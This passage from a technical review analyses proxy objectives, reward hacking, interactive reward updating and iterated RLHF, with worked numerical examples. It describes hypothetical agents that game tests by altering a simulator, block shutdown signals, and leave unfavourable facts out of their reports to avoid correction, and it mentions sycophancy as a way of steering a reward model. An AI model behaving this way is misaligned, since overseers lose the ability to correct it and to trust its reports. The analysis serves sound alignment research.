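| s₁ and s₃ | −17.5 | −17.5 |
| All three | 0 | 0 |

When s₃ can fall to −3, adding s₂ halves the damage but still leaves the designer far below the start, because the agent now takes everything from s₃. If s₃ could fall to −6, the patched proxy would end at −400. If its floor is −0.5, however, the same patch brings the designer from −1.09 to −0.21. A designer who can add only one attribute should therefore consider how much damage each of the others could do at its floor. Adding s₃ achieves almost nothing, because it was never at much risk.

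A proxy that includes every attribute can still fail if it misstates how they trade off. In the two-attribute example, suppose the proxy is s₁ + 0.99s₂. Each unit moved from s₂ to s₁ raises the proxy by 0.01, however scarce s₂ has become, so the agent drives s₂ to its floor. Wrong weights do less harm when the proxy has diminishing returns. If the proxy has the same form as the true utility but gives the s₂ term a quarter of its proper weight, the agent stops at a utility of −0.5, which is higher than at the start. With a tenth of the proper weight, it stops at −1.48, which is no improvement on the start.

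Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, prove a general version of this for a bounded set of feasible states. For any state in which no attribute can rise without another falling, some proxy that rises with every attribute has its maximum at that state. Optimizing a proxy can therefore lead to the worst such state for the designer. In their example, one proxy that rewards both the number of meals and customer satisfaction still leads a restaurant's agent to sacrifice satisfaction completely. They prove only that such proxies exist, and leave open how likely training is to produce one.

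### What economists concluded about test scores

Economists reached a similar result for human workers. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, discuss a proposal to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing in favor of the basic skills the tests cover.

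Suppose a teacher divides effort between basic skills, which the school can measure, and higher-order thinking, which it can't. The teacher puts some effort into both even without incentive pay. If risk plays no role, the best rate of pay for measured performance is

$$a = B_1 - B_2\,\frac{c_{12}}{c_{22}}.$$

B₁ and B₂ are the marginal benefits of effort on basic skills and on thinking. The c's are second derivatives of the teacher's cost of effort, and their ratio is how much effort on thinking each extra unit of effort on basic skills displaces. With B₁ = 1 and B₂ = 2, the best rate is 0.5 if each extra unit on basic skills displaces a quarter of a unit on thinking, and 0 if it displaces half a unit. If it displaces more, the school would do better to discourage measured performance. If each extra unit on basic skills instead adds a quarter of a unit on thinking, the best rate is 1.5.

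This last case violates the strict trade-off in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, where the agent can always exchange an unmentioned attribute for a mentioned one. Suppose that s₁ and s₂ in the two-attribute example depend on each other and can never differ by more than 2. The agent then has to stop at (1, −1), which is no worse than the start, even if s₂ has no floor. A designer should therefore ask both whether an attribute is missing and whether the agent can keep raising the score while that attribute falls.

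Holmstrom and Milgrom also analyze a home contractor whose timeliness can be measured but whose courtesy and attention to detail, which are essential to the job, cannot. How burdensome the work is depends only on total effort, and the contractor enjoys some work enough to do it without a reward. Any bonus for speed then draws all effort away from the unmeasured work and makes the job worthless, so a fixed wage is best even if the contractor does not mind risk. This result depends on optimistic tie-breaking, because a contractor on a fixed wage is indifferent about how to divide the effort and is assumed to follow the homeowner's wishes.

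Actual pay fits this pattern fairly well. Holmstrom and Milgrom cite research showing that electronics firms tended to employ their own salespeople, rather than use independent representatives, where individual sales were hard to measure. They also observe that manufacturers seldom pay by the piece, and often monitor quality closely when they do. This evidence is only suggestive, since firms with different pay schemes may differ in other ways. Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest giving the easily measured tasks to one worker and the rest to another, so that strong incentives for the measured tasks don't draw effort away from the others.

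### An index of distortion

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, adapt this analysis to AI. Their agent divides a fixed budget of effort among N dimensions of quality, with diminishing returns in each. The designer gives dimension i the weight wᵢ. The evaluation covers only K of the dimensions, with weights rᵢ. Unlike Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, they let the agent adopt the designer's aims in part. A number λ between 0 and 1, here unrelated to entropy, is the share of the agent's motivation that comes from the evaluation, and 1 − λ is the share that comes from the true utility. Their distortion index compares the agent's weight on each dimension with the designer's:

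$$D_i = \begin{cases} \lambda\, r_i/w_i + (1-\lambda) & \text{if the evaluation covers } i,\\ 1-\lambda & \text{if it does not.} \end{cases}$$

The uncovered dimensions have the lowest index. Wang and Huang prove that whenever λ > 0 and K < N, these dimensions receive less effort than the designer would choose and the designer's utility falls short of the best possible. They suggest calculating the index before deployment, using the reward model's gradients for rᵢ and expert judgments for wᵢ.

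Suppose a coding agent has λ = 0.5, and quality in each dimension is the square root of the effort spent on it:

| Quality | True weight | Weight in the evaluation | D | Ideal share of effort | Actual share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passing tests | 1 | 4 | 2.5 | 33% | 71% |
| Speed | 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 33% | 26% |
| Security | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 33% | 3% |

Because the budget is fixed, the agent puts too much effort into a dimension only if its index is high compared with the others. The threshold is the marginal value of the whole budget under the agent's weights divided by its marginal value under the designer's, which is 1.71 here. Wang and Huang use a threshold of 1, which misclassifies speed: its index is 1.5, yet it gets too little effort. They also claim that a dimension with a higher index gets more effort, but this requires equal true weights as well as equal returns to effort. An important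 dimension with a low index can easily get more effort than a trivial one with a high index.

A distortion also need not be large. In this example, the designer loses about 12% of the best possible utility. The loss is only about 23% even at λ = 1, where the agent neglects security entirely, because quality cannot fall below zero. Wang and Huang's production functions in effect give every attribute a floor.

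Having the agent partly share the designer's aims matters more when there is no floor. In the two-attribute example, the agent could maximize (1 − m)s₁ + mU, where m is the weight on the true utility U. With m = 0, it lowers s₂ forever. With m = 0.1, it stops at a utility of −7.2, and with m = 0.5, at −0.24. The designer ends up better off than at the start if m is above roughly 0.3. Theorem 2 no longer applies, since this agent's objective includes every attribute. But the designer can still lose a lot if m is small, so it isn't enough to know that m is positive.

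### More tools, more gaps

Wang and Huang argue that the gap widens as agents gain tools. Each tool adds at least one dimension of quality, and a fraction α of the pairs add another, such as whether the agent uses one tool's output properly in the next. With T tools there are then at least

$$N(T) = T + \alpha\,\frac{T(T-1)}{2}$$

dimensions. Suppose α is 0.2 and the designer evaluates one dimension per tool. Ten tools have 19 dimensions, of which the evaluation covers 53%. A hundred tools have 1,090, of which it covers 9%. In general, coverage approaches zero if each dimension costs at least some fixed amount to evaluate and the evaluation budget grows more slowly than T².

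Wang and Huang conclude from this that hacking grows worse without limit, but their proof of a loss does not show that the loss grows as coverage shrinks. Most of the new interactions may matter little to the designer, who may also be able to evaluate the finished product instead of each interaction. They reply that a single score provides only one dimension of feedback. But a single score equal to the true utility would lead the agent to divide its effort perfectly. Their result requires that the designer value some dimensions the score does not respond to, regardless of the number of scores. They propose giving the same model more tools and measuring the quality of what the evaluation leaves out, but have not run this experiment.

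### How much would a designer have to specify?

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) ask how many bits of information about the designer's preferences a fixed reward must contain before a highly capable agent can safely maximize it. They assume that the agent knows its environment and that its reward depends only on outcomes. In their example, a coding agent manages an electricity grid and is rewarded for fewer outages and more passed simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them, then changes the simulator so that the tests still pass. The designer could patch either trick after discovering it, but Marklund and colleagues argue that there are too many possible tricks to exclude in advance.

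They define catastrophe by comparison with two kinds of ignorance. A robot with a random policy falls over and does little harm. A superintelligent robot that maximizes a random reward function may rearrange the world in pursuit of something arbitrary. Performance is catastrophic if it falls below a threshold V between these two levels, on a scale where true reward is at most 1. To stay above V, the reward must contain at least

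$$\frac{1}{p}\left[V\log_2\frac{V}{v} + (1-V)\log_2\frac{1-V}{1-v}\right]$$

bits about the true reward. Here v is the average true reward from maximizing the best reward function chosen in ignorance, plus half a standard deviation. The number p is the greatest chance, averaged over possible environments, that a capable agent could bring about any one particular outcome. A small p raises the requirement because the designer has to identify many safe outcomes in case most prove unattainable.

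With V = 0.5, v = 0.01 and p = one in a million, the bound is about 2.3 million bits, or 290 kilobytes, which a designer could easily supply. Reducing v to 10⁻¹⁰⁰ raises it only to about 21 megabytes. Marklund and colleagues have much larger numbers in mind, because an outcome for the coding agent is its entire future history. Each outcome might take terabytes to specify, and the designer might need millions or billions of outcomes. The claim that no designer could provide enough information therefore depends on these estimates as well as on the theorem.

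It also depends on the strong assumption that the true rewards of different outcomes are statistically independent, so that learning one blackout is bad would reveal nothing about the next. In a second theorem, the agent generalizes perfectly within groups of similar outcomes, but not at all between groups. Marklund and colleagues argue that the number of bits required could still be huge, because similar outcomes may all be unattainable together. Human preferences have much more structure than this, and a reward that captured the structure could need far fewer bits.

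### Stopping before the maximum

Every result so far about unlimited harm assumes an agent that increases its objective as far as it can. Suppose the agent in the two-attribute example instead incurs a penalty of (β/2)t² for moving t units from the start, much as KL regularization penalizes a language model for moving away from its base model. The agent maximizes s₁ − (β/2)t² and stops at t = 1/β. With β = 1, it stops at the best feasible state. Any β above 0.5 leaves the designer better off than at the start, while β = 0.25 gives the designer −18.1.

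Marklund and colleagues prove a general result of this kind, called Goldilocks' Law. Some reward, combined with some limited amount of optimization, beats the best policy chosen in ignorance, however few bits the designer can communicate, provided that the best such policies sometimes differ in true value. The theorem does not identify the right amount of optimization. In the example, the proxy rises by 1 with every unit of movement, both before and after the best state, so a designer who watches only the proxy cannot tell when to stop. The designer must also observe s₂, and a designer who can do that may also be able to change the proxy along the way.

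## When does updating the objective keep the designer's utility rising?

In the two-attribute example, optimizing the proxy s₁ raises the designer's utility from (−1, 1) to (0, 0) and lowers it only after that. A designer who is watching could replace the proxy at that point or switch the agent off. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell add this option to their model and work out when it keeps utility rising.

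In the interactive version, the designer checks the state every δ units of time, sees how all the attributes have changed so far, and then keeps the proxy, replaces it, or stops the agent by sending the signal OFF. Every proxy can still mention at most J attributes. Between checks, the agent optimizes its current proxy. If the designer never changes the proxy, the model is the same as the original, and the unmentioned attributes fall to their floors.

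### An agent that wastes resources

A designer who sends OFF at the start neither gains nor loses utility, and no strategy guarantees a better result against the worst possible agent (Proposition 3). So far the model requires only that the agent raise the proxy, so in each unit of time an agent could raise s₁ by a tiny amount ε while lowering s₂ by 1/ε. If ε is 0.01 and the designer checks after only 0.05 units of time, s₁ has risen by 0.0005, s₂ has fallen from 1 to −4, and utility has dropped from −1.09 to about −55. A small enough ε causes a loss however short the interval is.

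Such an agent destroys resources for almost no benefit to its own score, so Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell rule it out by assuming that the agent is efficient. An efficient agent moves to a state only if no other feasible state has at least as high a proxy score while changing some attribute less and none more. The wasteful agent is not efficient because it could have reached the same s₁ by lowering s₂ by only 0.0005. An efficient content recommender may still reduce diversity, but only to gain revenue or engagement.

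### Choosing the proxy by sensitivity

Theorem 3 describes a proxy that is safe for a short distance. The designer ranks the attributes by their current sensitivity and mentions the J highest. Write s_J for the mentioned attributes and s_K for the rest. The proxy is the true utility with the unmentioned attributes frozen at their current values:

$$\tilde U(s_J) = U\big(s_J,\, s_K^{(0)}\big).$$

If every attribute in the proxy is strictly more sensitive than every attribute left out of it, an efficient agent that raises the proxy also raises the true utility within some neighborhood of the current state.

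The proof compares the utility lost from unmentioned attributes with the utility gained from mentioned ones. An efficient agent never raises an unmentioned attribute, since that would use resources without improving its score. It can only lower these attributes and put the freed resources into the mentioned ones. For some number α and positive margin m, the sensitivities of the mentioned attributes are at least α + m and those of the unmentioned ones are at most α − m. Each unit of resource that the agent moves then raises the utility by at least α + m and lowers it by at most α − m, a net gain of at least 2m. The sensitivities change along the way, but the resulting error grows with the square of the distance, while the gain grows in proportion to it, so the gain is larger over a short enough distance.

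At (−1, 1), the sensitivities are 2.72 for s₁ and 0.37 for s₂, so the designer should mention s₁. Utility then rises at an initial rate of 2.35 per unit. Mentioning s₂ instead would move the agent the other way, and utility would be −2.70 after half a unit. With s₁ as the proxy, the sensitivities become equal at (0, 0). The theorem guarantees no further gain there, so the designer sends OFF.

Here (0, 0) is also the best feasible state, but in other cases the guarantee can end before the best state is reached. In the three-attribute example, which starts at (−1, 1, 0), suppose the designer can mention only one attribute and picks s₁. The agent may then take resources from s₃ rather than from the more plentiful s₂. At (−0.5, 1, −0.5), s₁ and s₃ are equally sensitive, so no single-attribute proxy is certain to raise utility further. Utility has risen from −1.09 to −0.67, but the best feasible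 state has utility 0. In general, the guarantee ends when the J + 1 highest sensitivities are equal.

### How often the designer has to check

Proposition 4 extends the local gain by repeating the procedure. An agent moving slower than ε travels less than εδ between checks. If every state within that distance lies in the neighborhood from Theorem 3, utility rises until the next check, when the designer can choose a new proxy.

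In the two-attribute example, suppose the agent moves one unit of resource per unit of time. At each check, the designer mentions the more sensitive attribute, or sends OFF if the two are equal.

| Time between checks | Utility at successive checks, starting from −1.09 |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.26, 0 (the designer sends OFF) |
| 0.8 | −0.04, −0.37, −0.04, −0.37, … |
| 2 | −1.09, −1.09, −1.09, … |
| 3 | −5.52, −1.09, −5.52, … |

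Checking every 0.5 units captures the whole gain because the second check falls at (0, 0). With an interval of 3, the agent is at (2, −2) by the first check. The designer switches the proxy to s₂, and the agent passes back through the best state to reach (−1, 1) by the next check. Although the designer always picks the right proxy for the current state, utility is never higher at any check than it was at the start.

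A designer who also knows the agent's speed can avoid these cycles by sending OFF whenever the next interval would leave the agent at least as far from the best state as it is now. If the agent was worth starting, it then stops within half the distance it travels in one interval from the best state. With an interval of 0.5, this loses at most 0.06 in utility. With an interval of 3, the designer should never start the agent.

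Whether updates keep utility rising depends on how far the agent moves between checks. If the agent becomes six times as fast and the designer still checks every 0.5 units of time, utility is already −5.52 at the first check. A review schedule that worked for one agent can therefore fail for a faster one with the same proxy.

### Leaving the other attributes alone

Proposition 5 shows that the designer can reach the best state if the agent must also leave every unmentioned attribute unchanged. At each check, the designer mentions the most sensitive attribute and the least sensitive one. The agent can then only trade one for the other, and because nothing else changes, any gain in the proxy is an equal gain in true utility.

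This method can continue from (−0.5, 1, −0.5), where the single-attribute proxy got stuck. The designer mentions s₁ and s₂, and the agent evens them out at 0.25 each, which raises utility from −0.67 to −0.21. The designer next pairs s₃ with one of the other two, and utility rises to −0.05. It reaches −0.01 after another round and approaches 0 with further rounds.

In the proof, utility must converge because it rises in every round but can't exceed its maximum. If two attributes still had different sensitivities at the limit, another exchange would raise utility further, so all the sensitivities must be equal there. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume that U is concave and C is convex, which ensures that such a state is the best overall, not just a local peak.

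Under this restriction, the designer can also let the agent finish each round at any speed. The agent can't overshoot, because its proxy is highest at the best possible exchange. But the restriction is hard to implement, as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge. The designer has to stop the agent from affecting a large set of attributes, some of which the designer may not have thought of.

### What the designer has to know

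Even the weaker guarantee in Proposition 4 requires the designer to see the state, know their own sensitivities there, and react before the agent leaves the safe neighborhood. The agent must also accept each new proxy and not plan around the next one.

Neth doubts that a designer who needs a proxy could meet the first two conditions. Designers use proxies because some attributes are hard to measure, but any attribute may have to enter the proxy at some point. Calculating a sensitivity also requires measuring true utility. Neth questions why a designer who can do all this would use a proxy.

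One answer is that the designer checks only rarely, while an agent may consult its reward millions of times. The operator of a recommender could survey community well-being twice a year but not after every recommendation. The designer also doesn't need to know the full utility function. With J = 1, the designer only needs to know which attribute is most worth increasing now. This answer fails for attributes that the designer cannot measure even occasionally, or has never thought of.

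The result also assumes compactness, but Neth's objection to it matters less here than it did for the harm theorem. Replacing U with the bounded version, 1/(1 + e^(−U)), multiplies all the sensitivities at a given state by the same factor, so their ranking does not change. The designer therefore makes the same choices, and the agent follows the same path.

Neth suggests a version that requires less knowledge. The designer only has to notice whether true utility is rising or falling. When it falls, the designer stops the agent and looks for a better proxy. With a check every 0.5 units, the designer sees utility reach 0, lets the agent continue, and stops it at −0.26, keeping about three-quarters of the gain. But this version cannot guarantee any gain, since utility may fall from the start. The designer may also misread the cause of a fall if an unrelated event lowers utility while the agent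 is helping.

Delayed information is dangerous for both versions. Suppose the designer watches continuously and knows every sensitivity, but sees everything 2 units of time late. By the time the designer sees the agent at (0, 0), the agent has reached (2, −2), where utility is −5.52. The delay does as much damage as checking every 3 units.

LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, treats such gaps in information as a separate source of misalignment that can cause trouble even when the objective is right. He argues that these gaps grow as systems become more general and more widely deployed. If so, the designer's information about the state gets worse as there is more of it to monitor. LaCroix also notes that developers, users and other affected people may want different things. A series of updates could therefore keep raising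 the developer's utility while lowering everyone else's.

### The case for planned revision

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, compare rewards with contracts to argue that rewards should be revisable. A complete contract would specify what the agent earns for every action in every situation. Real contracts are incomplete because people can't foresee everything, drafting takes effort, and courts can't verify some facts. Rewards have similar gaps. For example, when OpenAI rewarded an agent for points in a boat-racing game, the agent circled around the targets collecting points without finishing the race.

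Parties to a contract sometimes leave gaps deliberately. If they expect to know more later, they may prefer to sign a simple agreement now and plan to renegotiate it, rather than write a detailed one based on poor information. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield see planned iteration on rewards as the equivalent of this renegotiation. The first proxy then doesn't have to cover everything, but it has to be safe until the first revision. The designer must also decide whether to deploy now or wait for better information, and in the two-attribute example an interval of 3 is a reason to wait.

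Marklund and colleagues' argument about how much information a fixed reward requires also supports revising the reward, because much of that information covers outcomes that may turn out to be unattainable. A designer who gives feedback as events unfold, or answers the agent's questions, needs to judge only the outcomes that are within reach. But the designer must judge them before the damage occurs, and Marklund and colleagues leave open when continual updating would avert catastrophe.

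Between revisions, legal and social norms also help fill a contract's gaps. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield imagine paying someone to carry boxes across a room, under a contract that doesn't mention the vase in the way. The worker walks around it, knowing that courts, employers and neighbors would blame anyone who broke it. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes knocks it over. The worker's restraint resembles the restriction in Proposition 5 but is more flexible. If the boxes held urgently needed medical equipment, most people would accept a broken vase, while a robot that had to leave everything else untouched would be stuck. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore want AI systems to learn to predict what a community would condemn, instead of following a fixed rule against side effects.

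### When the agent anticipates the update

The interactive model leaves out a cost of renegotiation. A worker who benefits from the old contract may demand payment to give it up, and the old contract determines how much. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest that a sufficiently strategic AI system might likewise need to be "bought out" of its original reward.

Suppose the agent in the two-attribute example is rewarded with the value of s₁ at time 4. If the designer doesn't stop it, the agent earns a reward of 3 and the designer's utility falls to −18.1. If the designer stops it at (0, 0), its reward is 0. An agent that plans ahead will therefore block the OFF signal if doing so reduces its reward by less than 3. The designer could offer a bonus equal to the reward the agent loses by stopping, but this leaves the agent indifferent, so the result depends on how it breaks ties. Any larger bonus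 gives the agent a reason to cause its own shutdown.

The size of this problem depends on the proxy. With s₁ as the reward, the agent gains 1 on the way to (0, 0) and gives up another 3 by stopping there. The proxy from Theorem 3 has diminishing returns, so the agent gains 1.72 on the way and gives up only 0.95. It still has a reason to resist, but a much weaker one relative to what it has already gained.

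Conitzer (2026), in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, considers making shutdown the agent's primary goal, with its useful task as a secondary goal or as the condition for being shut down. This would remove the agent's motive to resist shutdown. But Conitzer warns that such an agent might make major changes to the world to ensure nothing prevents it.

An agent can also resist correction without touching the switch. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield borrow a distinction from the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole between formal authority, the right to decide, and real authority, the ability to get one's choice carried out. A designer who can replace the proxy at any time but learns about s₂ only from the agent's reports has little real authority. If the agent expects the designer to replace the proxy after learning that s₂ has fallen, it has a reason to leave the fall out of its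 reports. The designer might try to judge whether the agent is misaligned by how readily it asks for guidance, since a misaligned agent loses more from being corrected, but the agent could choose to ask only about matters on which it already agrees with the designer.

### Which condition fails first

The time to react is likely to run out first, because an agent can act faster than the designer checks without even understanding that the designer exists. More frequent or automatic checks can help if the agent passes through intermediate states where the designer can see a problem developing.

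Cross and colleagues give an example without such states. An agent controls two railway switches, which together have four possible settings. It values three of them as the humans do, at 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, but it gives the fourth, in which two trains collide, a value of 1 instead of 0. The agent can go directly from the best setting to the collision, so the designer learns of the error only from the crash. Cross and colleagues also prove that when states vary continuously, a proxy can match human values as closely as desired almost everywhere and still have its maximum at the worst state, though they describe the proxy in their proof as unnatural. Theorem 3 avoids this problem because its proxy is exactly right about the attributes it includes.

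The designer's knowledge is the next condition at risk, because a more capable agent can change more of the world between checks and bring about states where the designer has no experience of what matters most. Resisting updates takes more capability, since the agent must model the designer and have some way to interfere. This failure is the most serious because it leaves the designer unable to correct the others. Conitzer points out that a policy of shutting a system down once it looks dangerous may fail because the system may by then be able to prevent the shutdown.

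Researchers disagree about how likely such resistance is. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) argues that existing arguments for it need substantial further assumptions and evidence, and that the technical remedies make models perform considerably worse. Neth mentions some evidence that current language models resist shutdown but considers it unclear how much of this is role-play. He still thinks getting an AI system to accept shutdown is probably easier than constructing the best proxy for every state. The two-attribute example supports this only if the designer checks often enough. With a check every 3 units, even an agent that obeys OFF immediately has already lowered utility to −5.52.

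## What happens when the reward is retrained on the agent's own behavior?

Designers of language models already update the objective in rounds, like the designer who replaces the proxy at each check. In iterated RLHF, they train a language model against a reward model, collect new judgments of the language model's latest answers, and retrain the reward model on them. The previous section's guarantee for updating assumed a designer who knows which attributes matter most at the current state. In iterated RLHF, the new proxy comes from ratings of recent answers and may be wrong about the answers the language model gives next.

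*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) describes each round as standard RLHF with new data. The latest policy writes two answers to each prompt, raters choose between them, and the designer fits the reward model r to their choices. The designer usually assumes that raters prefer answer y to answer y′ with probability 1/(1 + e^(r(y′) − r(y))).

### Why low error on old answers is not enough

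Suppose a model gives a harmful answer with probability 0.001 and otherwise gives answers worth 1. The harmful answer is worth −10, but the reward model scores it at 10. All its other scores are correct, so its average error on the model's answers is only 0.001 × 20 = 0.02. If raters judge 500 answers, there is a 61% chance that none of them is the harmful one, in which case the measured error is zero.

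Training the model on this reward with β = 1 raises the harmful answer's probability to 0.89, because the weights in the KL formula are 0.001e¹⁰ ≈ 22.0 for the harmful answer and 0.999e ≈ 2.7 for the rest. The average utility falls from 0.99 to −8.8, and the reward model's average error rises to 17.8.

This is an example of error-regret mismatch. The designer measures error on the old policy's answers, but regret depends on the new policy's answers. Training made the harmful answer 890 times as likely, which multiplied its contribution to the average error by the same factor. If the scores span a range R, this factor can be as large as e^{R/β}, so a low error on old data guarantees little about regret when β is small.

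Another round of ratings would correct this mistake, because raters would now see the harmful answer 89% of the time. But the retrained reward model may overrate some other rare answer, and the policy would then shift to that one, as the coding agent moved from hack A to hack B.

The corrections also depend on which answers the policy has given so far. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Duan and colleagues found that a reward model can work for the policy trained alongside it but fail when a designer reuses the finished model to train a new policy from a random start.

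### Over-optimization across four rounds

Wolf and colleagues tested whether retraining stops over-optimization or only delays it. Their policy was a language model with 410 million parameters, and their reward models had 70 or 160 million. A reward model with 7 billion parameters stood in for human raters. It labeled answers to 1,000 prompts per round and supplied the "gold" score used to measure true quality. They ran four rounds and repeated most setups eight times.

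In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the policy's KL divergence from its starting point passed about 200. By the fourth round, the gold score stayed positive even at high divergence for every way of combining the preference data, as long as each round restarted from the original policy. The gap between the reward model's score and the gold score also narrowed each round. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and some over-optimization remained after the fourth.

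The results depended on three choices:

| Choice | Options | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Preference data | Latest round, a fixed-size sample from all rounds, or everything | Keeping everything worked best |
| Reward model | Latest one, or a combination of all so far | Little difference with small reward models; combinations gained most from larger ones |
| Starting policy for each round | Original, latest, or a mixture | The original was the most reliable |

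When each round continued from the latest policy, the average gold score stayed at or below zero throughout the third and fourth rounds. A better reward model did not repair a policy that had already over-optimized an earlier reward model, partly because long training had left the policy's answers with too little variety to learn from. Restarting the policy avoids this problem but also discards the useful training.

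This experiment is good evidence that retraining brings the reward model closer to its rater. It cannot show whether the rater is right, because the same gold model provided the labels and scored the results.

The remaining over-optimization fits a prediction in *scaling laws for reward model overoptimization* that iterated RLHF would reduce "extremal" but not "regressional" Goodhart effects. Extremal effects occur when the policy reaches unusual answers whose scores no longer track quality, and new ratings of those answers help. Regressional effects occur because selecting for high scores also selects for errors that raise the score. For example, if quality and error vary equally and independently, an answer that scores 2 points above average is on average only 1 point better in quality. Retraining produces new errors, and optimization then selects for those.

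Wolf and colleagues also ask whether the rounds must eventually settle on a stable reward model, meaning one that would stay the same if the designer optimized the policy against it and then retrained it. A known theorem guarantees this if, among other conditions, a small change in the reward model causes only a small change in the policy's answers. They point out that this condition generally fails for reinforcement learning, because the policy can change abruptly.

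### The policy's influence on its next reward

Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026) argue in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* that the usual method omits part of the problem. They treat the policy as the leader and the reward model as the follower, because the policy's answers determine the data for the next reward model.

Write θ for the policy's parameters, φ for the reward model's parameters, and J(θ, φ) for the average score of the policy's answers minus the KL penalty. Retraining produces φ\*(θ), the parameters that best fit the ratings of the answers from policy θ. A policy trained with this in mind would maximize J(θ, φ\*(θ)), whose slope has two parts:

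$$\frac{dJ}{d\theta} \;=\; \underbrace{J_\theta}_{\text{standard}} \;+\; \underbrace{J_\phi\,\frac{d\phi^*}{d\theta}}_{\text{steering}}.$$

Standard RLHF treats the reward model as fixed, so it uses only the first part. The second part measures how a change in the policy's answers alters the next reward model and, through that model, the policy's score. Implicit differentiation gives dφ\*/dθ, as it did for the agent's best response.

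Suppose the coding agent does honest work (worth 6) with probability q and uses hack B (worth −20) otherwise. The reward model cannot distinguish the two, so it gives both the same score s. Retraining sets s to the average utility of the agent's work, 26q − 20. The standard part of the slope is zero, because at any fixed s the agent scores the same whatever it does. The steering part is 26, because more honest work raises the score that all the agent's work receives after retraining.

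Gauthier and colleagues show that including the steering part is equivalent to giving each answer y an effective reward

$$\tilde r(y) = r(y) + g \cdot I(y).$$

Here I(y), the influence of y, is how the reward model's parameters would shift if y had slightly more weight in the training data. The vector g measures how the policy's average score responds to such a shift. In the example, s is the only parameter, g is 1 and I(y) is U(y) − s, so the effective reward is U(y). This is 6 for honest work and −20 for hack B, although the reward model cannot distinguish them.

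The same idea applies to larger reward models. If the designer fits one by least squares with an unrestricted constant term, its errors average to zero over the training answers. When the model is retrained on the policy's answers, its average score on them therefore equals the policy's average true utility. A policy that fully anticipates retraining maximizes true utility minus the KL penalty, even if the reward model scores individual answers incorrectly.

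This argument requires ratings that reflect true utility. It is also inexact for most RLHF, which uses comparisons that determine only the differences between scores, not their overall level. When the argument doesn't hold, anticipation can work against the designer. Gauthier and colleagues themselves describe sycophancy, or telling people what they want to hear, as an optimal strategy for a policy that can steer the reward model into overrating it.

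### How retraining can preserve an error

Leaving out the steering part can lead to what Gauthier and colleagues call alignment collapse, in which the policy exploits the reward model's errors and the resulting data reinforce them. They prove that this happens in a simple case where an answer is a vector y and the reward model gives it a linear score, w·y. With a penalty of (β/2)‖y‖² on large answers, the policy's best response is y = w/β, which points in the same direction as w. Each retraining step adds or subtracts a multiple of y, so it can change the length of w but never its direction. A wrong initial direction stays wrong because the policy never produces an answer that would reveal the mistake.

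For example, let the true utility be 10e^(−0.2d²), where d is the distance from the ideal answer (2, 0), and let β be 0.2. Suppose w starts as a short vector in the direction (0.8, 0.6). The best answer in that direction has a true utility of 7.5, but the reward model scores it at 0.5 when the policy reaches it. Retraining corrects this underestimate by making w longer, which pushes the policy past the best answer. The policy settles 3.79 units from the origin, where the score and the true utility are both 2.87. The reward model now has no error on the policy's answers, yet the designer gets less than a third of the maximum utility. A policy that anticipated accurate retraining would choose roughly (1.9, 0), which has a true utility of 9.98.

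### Adding the missing part back

Calculating the exact steering term is impractical for a large reward model because it requires an inverse Hessian. Gauthier and colleagues approximate it by adding

$$-\gamma\,\big(r(y) - U(y)\big)\,\|\nabla_\phi r(y)\|^2$$

to the reward for each answer. The coefficient γ sets the strength of the correction, and the last factor measures how strongly the answer's score responds to changes in the reward model's parameters. The correction lowers the reward for overrated answers and raises it for underrated ones.

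This "relaxed" version needs the true utility U, which a designer normally doesn't have. A second version, "lookahead", uses the last two reward models to estimate the error. If an answer's score fell in the latest retraining, the earlier reward model had probably overrated it, so the correction lowers its reward further.

They first tested the relaxed version in a simulation with ten-dimensional answers and a true utility that peaks at 10. The reward model was a neural network with two layers of 32 units, trained on the 50 most recent answers. Over 4,000 rounds, the standard method moved toward the peak and then drifted away, while the corrected method reached it. The same difference appeared across five random seeds.

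Simpler changes also helped the standard method. A reward model with 256 units per layer largely eliminated the collapse, and so did keeping all past answers in the training data, although increasing the number kept from 1 to 500 did not reliably help. Wolf and colleagues also found that keeping all the preference data works best. A designer who can use a larger reward model and keep a full history should probably try those first.

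The theory also assumes that the reward model's training loss is strongly convex. In the simulation, this was false at all 81 points that Gauthier and colleagues checked. Their approximation usually gave nearly the same direction as the formula with the inverse Hessian, but without convexity that formula may not describe how the reward model responds.

### The language model experiment

The second test used Llama-3.2-1B, a language model with about a billion parameters. For each of 500 prompts, the policy wrote eight short answers, and training made the highest-scoring one more likely. A frozen copy of Llama-3.2-1B supplied the "true" preferences. The trained policies then answered 817 questions from TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions, and another model, Qwen3.5-9B, compared their answers.

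| Comparison | Wins | Losses | Ties | Win rate without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relaxed against standard | 440 | 256 | 121 | 63.2% |
| Lookahead against standard | 242 | 201 | 374 | 54.6% |
| Relaxed against lookahead | 446 | 232 | 139 | 65.8% |

The 63.2% overstates what a designer could expect in practice, because the relaxed correction uses the true preferences to choose among the eight answers and the standard method does not. The 54.6% for lookahead is the fairer comparison, and it falls to 52.5% if ties count as half a win. The one-sided test gives a p-value of 0.029, so a two-sided test would narrowly miss the usual 0.05 threshold. Each method also had only one training run, so random variation in training could explain a difference this small.

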